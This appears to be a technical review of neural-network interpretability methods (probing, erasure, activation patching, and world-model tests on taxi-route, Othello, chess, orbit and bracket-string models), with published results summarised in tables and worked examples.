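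They then removed 16 features at a time.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with alignment 0.5 and activity 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's reading, while one with alignment 0.1 and activity 2 adds 0.2. Taking activity into account produced the most effective set of features in the table. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model did use something along that direction, but the probe's weights alone did not show which features mattered. The study covers one layer of one model.

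### What erasure removes

Causal tests can mislead too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeats the BERT experiment. Erasing grammatical relations by the original procedure took 779 projections, although each representation has only 768 numbers. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%, so the fall is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

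*Mean projection* removes one direction per class, the difference between the average representation of that class and the average of all the others. With 41 classes, word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when 41 random directions were removed. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy was 86.8%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the first result suggested.

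Correlated variables remain a problem even with more precise erasure. If 95% of discs are red and 95% of squares are blue, the difference between the average disc and the average square includes much of the difference between red and blue. Erasing it also damages the network's information about colour, so a network that sorts by colour may appear to depend on shape.

Linear erasure can also remove too little. Suppose two neurons each output 0 or 1, and the picture shows a disc exactly when their outputs differ. If all four combinations are equally common, discs and squares have the same average activations, so mean projection removes nothing. A later layer can still compute the shape. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. After they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes for it on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual.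 So when erasure doesn't change the output, the network may have ignored the property or rebuilt it.

### Patches that wake dormant pathways

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it, but can produce activations that no real input would. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

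h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it has no effect on the output at the values it takes on real inputs but would at other values. Only the third affects the output on real inputs.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the same output. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and match in h₂, and the patch splits this difference by adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch produces the expected answer without changing h₃, the unit that normally carries the information.

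Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They searched one layer of neurons for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, although patching the entire layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect fell to 14%. Patching along a direction in the model's main stream of activations reversed the preference, and most of that effect remained after the same removal.

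Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider the evidence weak, since the suspect patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components share a signal. Wu and colleagues also show that the removal check can reject a genuine direction. Applied to h₃ in the small network, it leaves an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is 1.8 only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling that part to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The check cannot distinguish the two in a network with a single output.

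*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. To find out when this matters, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment, and switching them off showed which patches relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they searched for directions that would change the answer. For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Distance from natural activations did not identify these misleading patches, which in this task tended to stay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

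A better check limits each later neuron to the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect remains. It worked well when a pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test that deliberately excluded the main genuine directions. So false successes may be rare in ordinary use, though the check could have missed some.

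### Backup and counterweights

When one part of a network is changed, other parts may compensate. This *self-repair* can hide a component's importance, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports for language models with some attention heads removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that the compensation is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts.

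Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backup is already active before anyone removes anything. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers changed this main signal gradually and measured how much other parts of the network contributed. For 68 of the 81 parts they tested, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

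contribution = a + gλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main signal is neutral and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. The constants a and g differ from part to part. g was negative for 52 parts, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*.

Suppose the main signal adds 5 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight has a = 0 and g = −2. The normal total is 5 − 2 = 3. Neutralizing the main signal removes both its 5 points and the counterweight's −2, leaving 0. The score falls by only 3, which understates the main signal's contribution of 5 even though no backup has switched on.

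### Variables that become important after a shift

A counterweight with a = 2 and g = −2 contributes nothing while the main signal is normal, so removing it in that case would suggest that the network does not use it. But the counterweight would add 2 points if the main signal became neutral. A distribution shift that weakens the main signal might have the same effect. Ahmad and colleagues changed activations directly and did not test such a shift.

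A threshold can hide a variable even more completely. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for a disc or −1 for a square, subtracts 2 if the picture is coloured, and outputs zero whenever the total is negative. On coloured pictures the total is −1 or −3, so the neuron outputs zero and swapping the shape changes nothing. On grey pictures it outputs 1 for a disc and 0 for a square. A causal test on coloured pictures would correctly show that the network's output does not depend on this neuron, but that result would not hold for grey ones. A shortcut could be inactive during testing in the same way and begin to cause errors after deployment.

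Information about where phrases end became slightly useful to BERT when the word it had to predict was hidden. With the word visible in the input, erasing this information from the final representations did not reduce accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and repeated the procedure, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after removing random directions.

An engineer could look for such variables by weakening the dominant signal in steps and repeating the causal test at each step. That would cover only the signals the engineer thought to weaken, and the new conditions might change a different signal.

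## Taxi routes and board games: sequence models that merge different states

A variable can have no effect on a network's next answer and still determine which later answers are right. This often happens in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next turn on a taxi route or the next move in a game.

In a simple game, players take turns dropping discs into either of two columns, which hold three discs each, until both are full. In position A, the left column holds two discs and the right holds one. In position B, the left holds one and the right holds two. Both columns are open in both positions, so the legal next moves are the same. But another disc on the left fills that column in A and leaves it open in B, so the continuation "left, left" is legal only from B.

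Two histories are *equivalent* if exactly the same continuations are valid after both, and a *state* is a set of equivalent histories. "Left, left, right" and "right, left, left" both lead to position A, so they belong to the same state. A model has lost a variable if it treats two histories as the same when they lead to different states, such as A and B.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss this loss. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version of the game with seven columns of 1,000 spaces. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven encodes nothing about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

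### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and a third on random walks through the streets. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

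The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They then ran two tests:

- The *merge* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and samples up to 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first. The model passes if it also accepts all of them after the second.
- The *distinguish* test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are valid after only the first. *Recall* is the share of these that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really are valid after only the first.

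In the small game, three shortest continuations are legal from B but not from A: "left, left", "left, right, left" and "right, left, left". A model that finds only "left, left" has a recall of one third, and one that always accepts both columns has a recall of zero.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Merge | Distinguish: precision | Distinguish: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
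| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

All three trained models made valid turns nearly every time (the figures are rounded). The shortest-path model also found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

A low merge score means details of the route that no longer matter still affect the model's predictions, not that the model has lost a variable. Only a low distinguish score shows that the model treats different states alike. Even then, the state may still be readable inside the network, as it was here for about nine in ten positions.

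### Which score anticipated the detours

Vafa and colleagues then forced the models off their chosen routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random valid one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
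| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest paths average about 39 turns, so at a rate of 1% only about a third of them contain any detour. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that one detour was often enough to make the model fail.

The distinguish scores predicted this result best. They were close to 100% for the random-walk model, which coped with detours, and below 40% for the two models that did not. Next-turn validity did not predict the failures. The merge score and the state probe also ranked the random-walk model first, but its merge score of 50% would have suggested a much less reliable model, and few people would expect a model with a 91% probe score to fail so badly.

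This comparison covers only three models and has a confound. Random turns are normal in random walks but unusual in shortest paths, so the detours were a much smaller distribution shift for the random-walk model. The tests also required the true street map and used randomly generated histories. They are not markers in the strict sense, because they already measure behaviour on something close to the detours.

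The results also depend on the 1% threshold. A model trained on shortest paths can be expected to give a legal but roundabout turn a low probability, which the test then counts as a rejection. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the random-walk model's merge score rose to 79%, with distinguish scores of 100% and 97%. The shortest-path model's distinguish scores stayed at 29% for both precision and recall, so its failure to distinguish states is a more robust finding than the random-walk model's failure to merge them.

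### Is the map missing?

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. For the random-walk model, the map had streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over existing streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes what this implies about the network's internal representation. It examined the activations of the random-walk model and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A network can hold an accurate map and still make errors when it tracks its position or chooses a turn. The paper recommends studying these processes separately instead of looking for one complete world model in one layer.

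Some of the errors also depend on the architecture and the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that using 48 layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while making the layers wider helped very little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training models to predict several turns at once improved the merge score but slightly reduced precision on the distinguish test, so training that merges equivalent histories can also merge histories that are not equivalent.

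### A board that researchers can read and edit

Experiments with the board game Othello provide stronger evidence that a sequence model can represent state. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of squares. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When all games starting with one particular move of the four available were left out of training, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

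A probe with one hidden layer read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes for black, white and empty had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to the labels. When they relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour moves next, and a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from its two variables.

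Some of this accuracy requires little understanding of the game, because a probe can often guess a disc's colour from who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline in which no disc ever changes colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy.

To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding the probe's direction for the new owner to the activations.

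The model appears to use more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to keep using the board as well.

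Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Li and colleagues' models. The model trained on random games scored 98% on the merge test and 99% and 100% on the distinguish test, and at least 97% of its games remained legal at every rate of random detours. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on the merge test and 65% and 27% on the distinguish test, and 5% of its games remained legal with detours on 10% of moves. A nonlinear probe could still read the board from this model with an error rate of 9.4%.

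### What a new task builds on

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such a model would use the board when learning something new. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each board, so that all histories leading to the same board have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled histories.
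3. Record its predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

The labels of unseen boards are arbitrary, so individual predictions have no correct answer. The two scores instead depend on which histories receive the same prediction across the 100 runs. One score measures whether histories with the same board get matching predictions, and the other measures whether histories with different boards get different ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last two columns divide the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves match.

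| Architecture | Same board treated alike | Different boards kept apart | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

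All five architectures were more likely to confuse two boards if the boards had the same legal moves. Pretraining also made different boards harder to distinguish. The transformer's score for distinguishing them was 0.843 when fine-tuning started from random weights and 0.624 when it started from the pretrained model.

In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. The models seemed to recover enough of the board to choose a move, but not all of it.

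However, grouping boards by legal moves explains little of the overall shortfall. The transformer scored 0.624 on all pairs of different boards and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore be rare in this test, and the model also confused many boards whose legal moves differed.

A model that uses the board could also confuse two openings whose boards differ by only a few discs, because it may make similar predictions for similar boards even if it reads every disc correctly. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, which could account for part of the difference between the last two columns.

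The probe's value as a predictor is also doubtful. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. They combined the two scores into a ratio and reported absolute correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. Recalculating the correlations from their published scores gives the same values with a negative sign, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio strongly affects the correlations, but they are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

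Pretraining did help the transformer judge which colour had more discs. Its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. The pretrained model must have contained something useful about the board, even though it did not rely on the whole board when it had only 100 arbitrary labels to learn from.

### How both Othello results can hold

In the two-column game, a network can use the board for its moves but ignore part of it in a new task. For example, a middle layer might store the number of discs in each column, while the last layer stores only whether each column is open.

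| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 2 right |
| Last layer | Both open | Both open |
| Legal moves now | Left or right | Left or right |
| Legal moves after a disc on the left | Right only | Left or right |

A probe on the middle layer can read the position perfectly. Changing the left count in A from 2 to 3 makes the network stop offering the left column, so the count affects its output. Changing it from 2 to 1 has no effect on the current move.

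If the network is then fine-tuned to output 1 for position A, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts how the output is computed from the last layer, the network will also output 1 for B, because the last layer's activations are the same for both. The middle layer still encodes the counts, and more training could teach the network to use them. As with pretrained language models, what a network learns from a small dataset depends on how easily it can extract each variable.

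A transformer can discard the counts from its last layer without making later mistakes in the original game, because it processes the whole history again at the next move and can recompute them. A recurrent network has to carry forward whatever it will need. This may be why the transformer did worst in Vafa and colleagues' simpler test of tracking a walker's position on a line.

With 500 labelled fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's score for telling different boards apart rose from 0.624 to 0.853. But its score for treating the same board alike fell from 0.703 to 0.578, so the extra examples did not simply make the model rely on the board.

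*MetaOthello* (2026) describes one definition of a world model as an internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed. The editing results fit this definition. Vafa and colleagues also require new learning to follow the state. Othello-GPT meets the first standard, and the models in the 2025 experiments mostly fail the second.

### Orbits: a different description of the same motion

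Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they applied the inductive bias probe, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

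They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. An automatic search for a formula that matched the model's predictions found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor with access to the true state.

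In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the model's input was encoded. The original work divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its list had an R² of only 0.86.

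Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates. A model given only the two most recent positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with a linear-probe R² of 0.999. A model given 100 positions encoded the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9, but it encoded the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and predicted future positions more accurately.

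The second model still had the information needed to determine the force, even though the force was hard to decode from it, because the sun's strength is fixed in these simulations and a planet's position alone determines the force. The model had organized its information around the shape of the orbit, which was more useful for the training task. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

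### Chess models that fail on unusual games

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, look for failures without choosing a probability threshold. Their program plays legal chess moves against a sequence model to provoke an illegal reply. At each turn, it picks the move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

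They trained 24 models. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games, but none was reliable against this opponent. The model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with ten moves from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

Random training data did not protect the chess models the way it protected the taxi and Othello models. A model trained on 10 million random chess games made an illegal move in 97% of games against the same opponent, even when the games began with familiar moves. Random data therefore does not offer this protection in every game, or at least not in this kind of test.

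Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer, then chose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. This was a weak way to provoke errors. In 81% of the cases where the model trained on human games did make an illegal move, the board read by the probe showed that the move was illegal, so the last layer contained the information needed to reject it.

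They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their models. But they probed and measured only the last layer, whereas the successful Othello edits also changed earlier layers. The board could still matter in a chess model's middle layers, as phrase boundaries did in BERT.

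## Must a predictive internal feature be causally used? Two experiments

Balogh and Jelasity could read the board from chess models that seemed to make little use of it. Such results might lead an engineer to ignore any internal feature that has no causal role. Two experiments used internal features to predict behaviour on shifted inputs, and they seem to disagree about whether a predictive feature needs a causal role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) forecast which rule a small network would follow, using features that sometimes worked against that rule. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role best predicted whether a language model's answers were right.

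### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. The *counting* rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nesting* rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

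counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)((( | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Shifted test |

The two rules give the same label to every training string and opposite labels to all 1,000 strings in the shifted test. Li and colleagues score the test by the nesting rule, so nesting is the core variable and equal counts are the shortcut. A network that rejects every test string gets 100% accuracy, and one that relies on equal counts gets 0%.

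The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Li and colleagues trained 15 randomly varied copies of each combination. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type, but on the shifted strings, 66 accepted every string and only 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could move accuracy on the shifted strings by more than 90 percentage points.

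Another 18 networks followed neither rule on the shifted strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for strings of the training type, because it wrongly accepts about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove unneeded weights. If the suggestion is right, these networks contain a shortcut that is inactive in ordinary testing but determines their answers after a shift. The evidence is behavioural, since Li and colleagues did not locate the mechanism inside the networks.

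### Attention heads that track violations

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The bracket networks produce their answer at a marker after the string, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributed its attention from that marker.

They call position j a *violation* if o(j) < c(j). In the string)( only the third symbol is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on all the other positions, whichever group has the larger weights. A *hierarchical head* does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types:

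- A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to the violations.
- A *sign-matching* head gives more weight to the violations if the last symbol is one, and to the other positions if it is not.

In the string `()))`, both types of head attend to the third and fourth symbols. In `())(((`, the violation-detecting head attends to the third symbol and the sign-matching head attends to all the others. Every shifted string ends with equal counts, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head that keeps to its pattern will therefore attend to everything except the violations.

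This measurement avoids the problem of inseparable variables. Both rules give every training string the same label, but counting needs only the final totals, while nesting also depends on the order of the brackets. Both rules reject `))` and `((()`, but only the first string contains violations. A head that picks out violations is therefore a marker in the strict sense, since a counting network doesn't need one and an engineer can detect it without any shifted strings.

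### Forecasting the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the shifted strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so the other 32% may have used a method that leaves no visible pattern.

Finding a hierarchical head is thus strong evidence that a network will generalize, but its absence is weak evidence that the network will fail, because a network can compute nesting in several ways and the head is a sign of only some of them. Finding a core variable with a probe is weak evidence that the network will generalize, but the variable's absence is strong evidence that it will fail, because a network cannot use a variable it has lost.

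Li and colleagues also tested the marker on networks kept out of the analysis. They report the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing. They compared the hierarchical head with two other predictors. One was a classifier using five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and no information about violations. The other used only the training settings (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay).

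| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, the settings alone predict the rule better than the networks' internals do, so there is no need to look inside. The one-layer networks, a third of the population, also raise all three scores in that column. They are easy to classify because none of them follows the nesting rule or has a hierarchical head.

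The last column is a harder test because the held-out networks in each round share the same depth and weight decay. One-layer networks are excluded because none of them nest. Predictions from the training settings are almost certain to fail here, since only the number of heads still varies. The score of 0.73 is therefore the better estimate of what the hierarchical head adds. It is clearly better than guessing, but far from reliable for any single network.

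The five attention statistics do slightly better than the hierarchical head in both columns. Understanding what the head computes made the marker easier to find and explain, but not more accurate. However, the classifier that uses the statistics has to learn from networks whose behaviour on shifted strings is already known.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the networks used these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the shifted strings fell in networks with a violation-detecting head, as one would expect if the head helps apply the nesting rule, but rose in networks with a sign-matching head. Both types of head were about equally good signs that a network followed the nesting rule, even though the sign-matching heads lowered accuracy. Accuracy changed in the same directions when Li and colleagues flattened one head at a time,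 and when they replaced each head's pattern with its average pattern.

However, the opposite effects appear when Li and colleagues classify the heads by what they do on the *shifted* strings. Before deployment, an engineer could classify them only on strings of the training type. When the heads are sorted that way, the contrast disappears, and flattening attention tended to lower accuracy for both types. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on training strings consistently favour violations on the shifted ones, and so act like violation-detecting heads there. The experiment shows that a predictive feature can work against the rule it predicts, but it does not show that the marker available before deployment usually does.

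Flattening attention lowered accuracy on strings of the training type by an average of only 0.6%. The size of this effect correlated weakly (0.24) with the effect on the shifted strings, which may be partly because the first effect varied so little. Even so, an engineer who ran the causal test before deployment would have concluded that these attention patterns were unimportant, although they strongly influenced behavior after the shift.

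Li and colleagues propose that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models could behave similarly, since their contribution depends on the strength of another signal. In either case, a feature's causal role depends on both the network and the data.

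### How a feature can predict a rule and oppose it

Suppose one part of a network detects violations and adds 3 to the score for "reject". A sign-matching head, which attends to the rest of the string, subtracts 1, leaving a total of 2, so the network rejects the string. Flattening the head's attention raises the total to 3, and the network now also rejects some strings that it had narrowly accepted. A network that only counts never computes violations, so it has neither part. The head is therefore a good sign of the nesting rule across many networks, even though it weakens the rule in every network that has it.

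Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that the sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning to nest. They also suggest that the heads may instead help on familiar strings and malfunction on shifted ones. They reject the idea that the heads are leftovers from early training, because networks trained with weight decay have more of them. They did not test either of the first two explanations further.

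They compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different tolerance for painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. For the same reason, an engineer should not try to improve a network by training it to have sign-matching heads. The heads might appear without the computation that normally comes with them, and they would then no longer be a useful predictor.

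Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation can guide repair once it makes correct predictions about new conditions. The sign-matching heads predicted behaviour on new *inputs*, but using them to predict the effect of an *intervention* would have given the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of interpretability methods and give attention patterns a failing mark for prediction. The bracket networks are a counterexample, at least on a small scale.

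### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep?" A network can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training examples, but they differ in "The dog who doesn't bark does sleep", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does".

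The marker is a head in the first three of the six layers that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the network writes the question. It must do this in at least 80% of examples of the training type. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply the following counts.

| | Mostly moves the main auxiliary | Mostly moves the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
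| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Does not have the head | 8 | 12 |

The head predicts the right rule for 57 of the 79 networks, or 72%. Always guessing "main auxiliary" would be right for 53, or 67%, so the gain is small. On held-out networks, the AUROC was 0.76. These networks differ only in their random starting points and data order, so training settings could not have helped the prediction.

The training data also don't fully support the head's name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". The main auxiliary is always first in the training sentences, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would produce the same pattern. Because the training data can't separate these two variables, 14 networks may have the head but follow the other rule. The violation-tracking heads are better evidence because violations are visible in the training strings.

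Flattening the attention of these heads changed accuracy on the shifted sentences by less than one percentage point on average and caused no errors on familiar ones. This test therefore detected no sign that the predictive feature helped or hindered the rule.

### Locating a causal variable

Huang and colleagues studied one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were wrong. They began with tasks for which earlier researchers had at least partly described the model's method. One is the naming task that Makelov and colleagues also used, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John were at the school. John gave a book to" with the name that is not repeated. The model first computes the position of that name (first or second), then produces the name in that position.

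The position is a causal variable, and Huang and colleagues needed to find where the model encodes it. They used *distributed alignment search*, which comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It relies on interchange interventions that copy only the part of the source's representation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h′ = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

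The rows of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors. QᵀQ h is the part of h that lies along those directions, and (I − QᵀQ) h is the rest, where I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose h has two numbers and Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If h_base is (1, 2), its value along Q is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If h_source is (5, 0), its value is 3.0. The swap raises the base's value by 0.8, so it adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_base, which gives (1.48, 2.64). The part of h_base at right angles to Q stays the same.

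The search for Q is a form of training:

1. Choose a base and a source at random from prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. Work out what the model should answer after the swap if Q contains the position and nothing else. If the source's position is "first", the answer should be the first name in the *base* sentence.
3. Swap the subspace, let the later layers finish, and record the probability p of that answer.
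4. Adjust Q to reduce −log p, without changing the model's weights, and repeat with new pairs.

Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each search. The share of pairs on which the model gives the expected answer measures how well Q captures the variable. Such a search can find dormant pathways, as Makelov and colleagues warned, but here the located variable must also predict errors.
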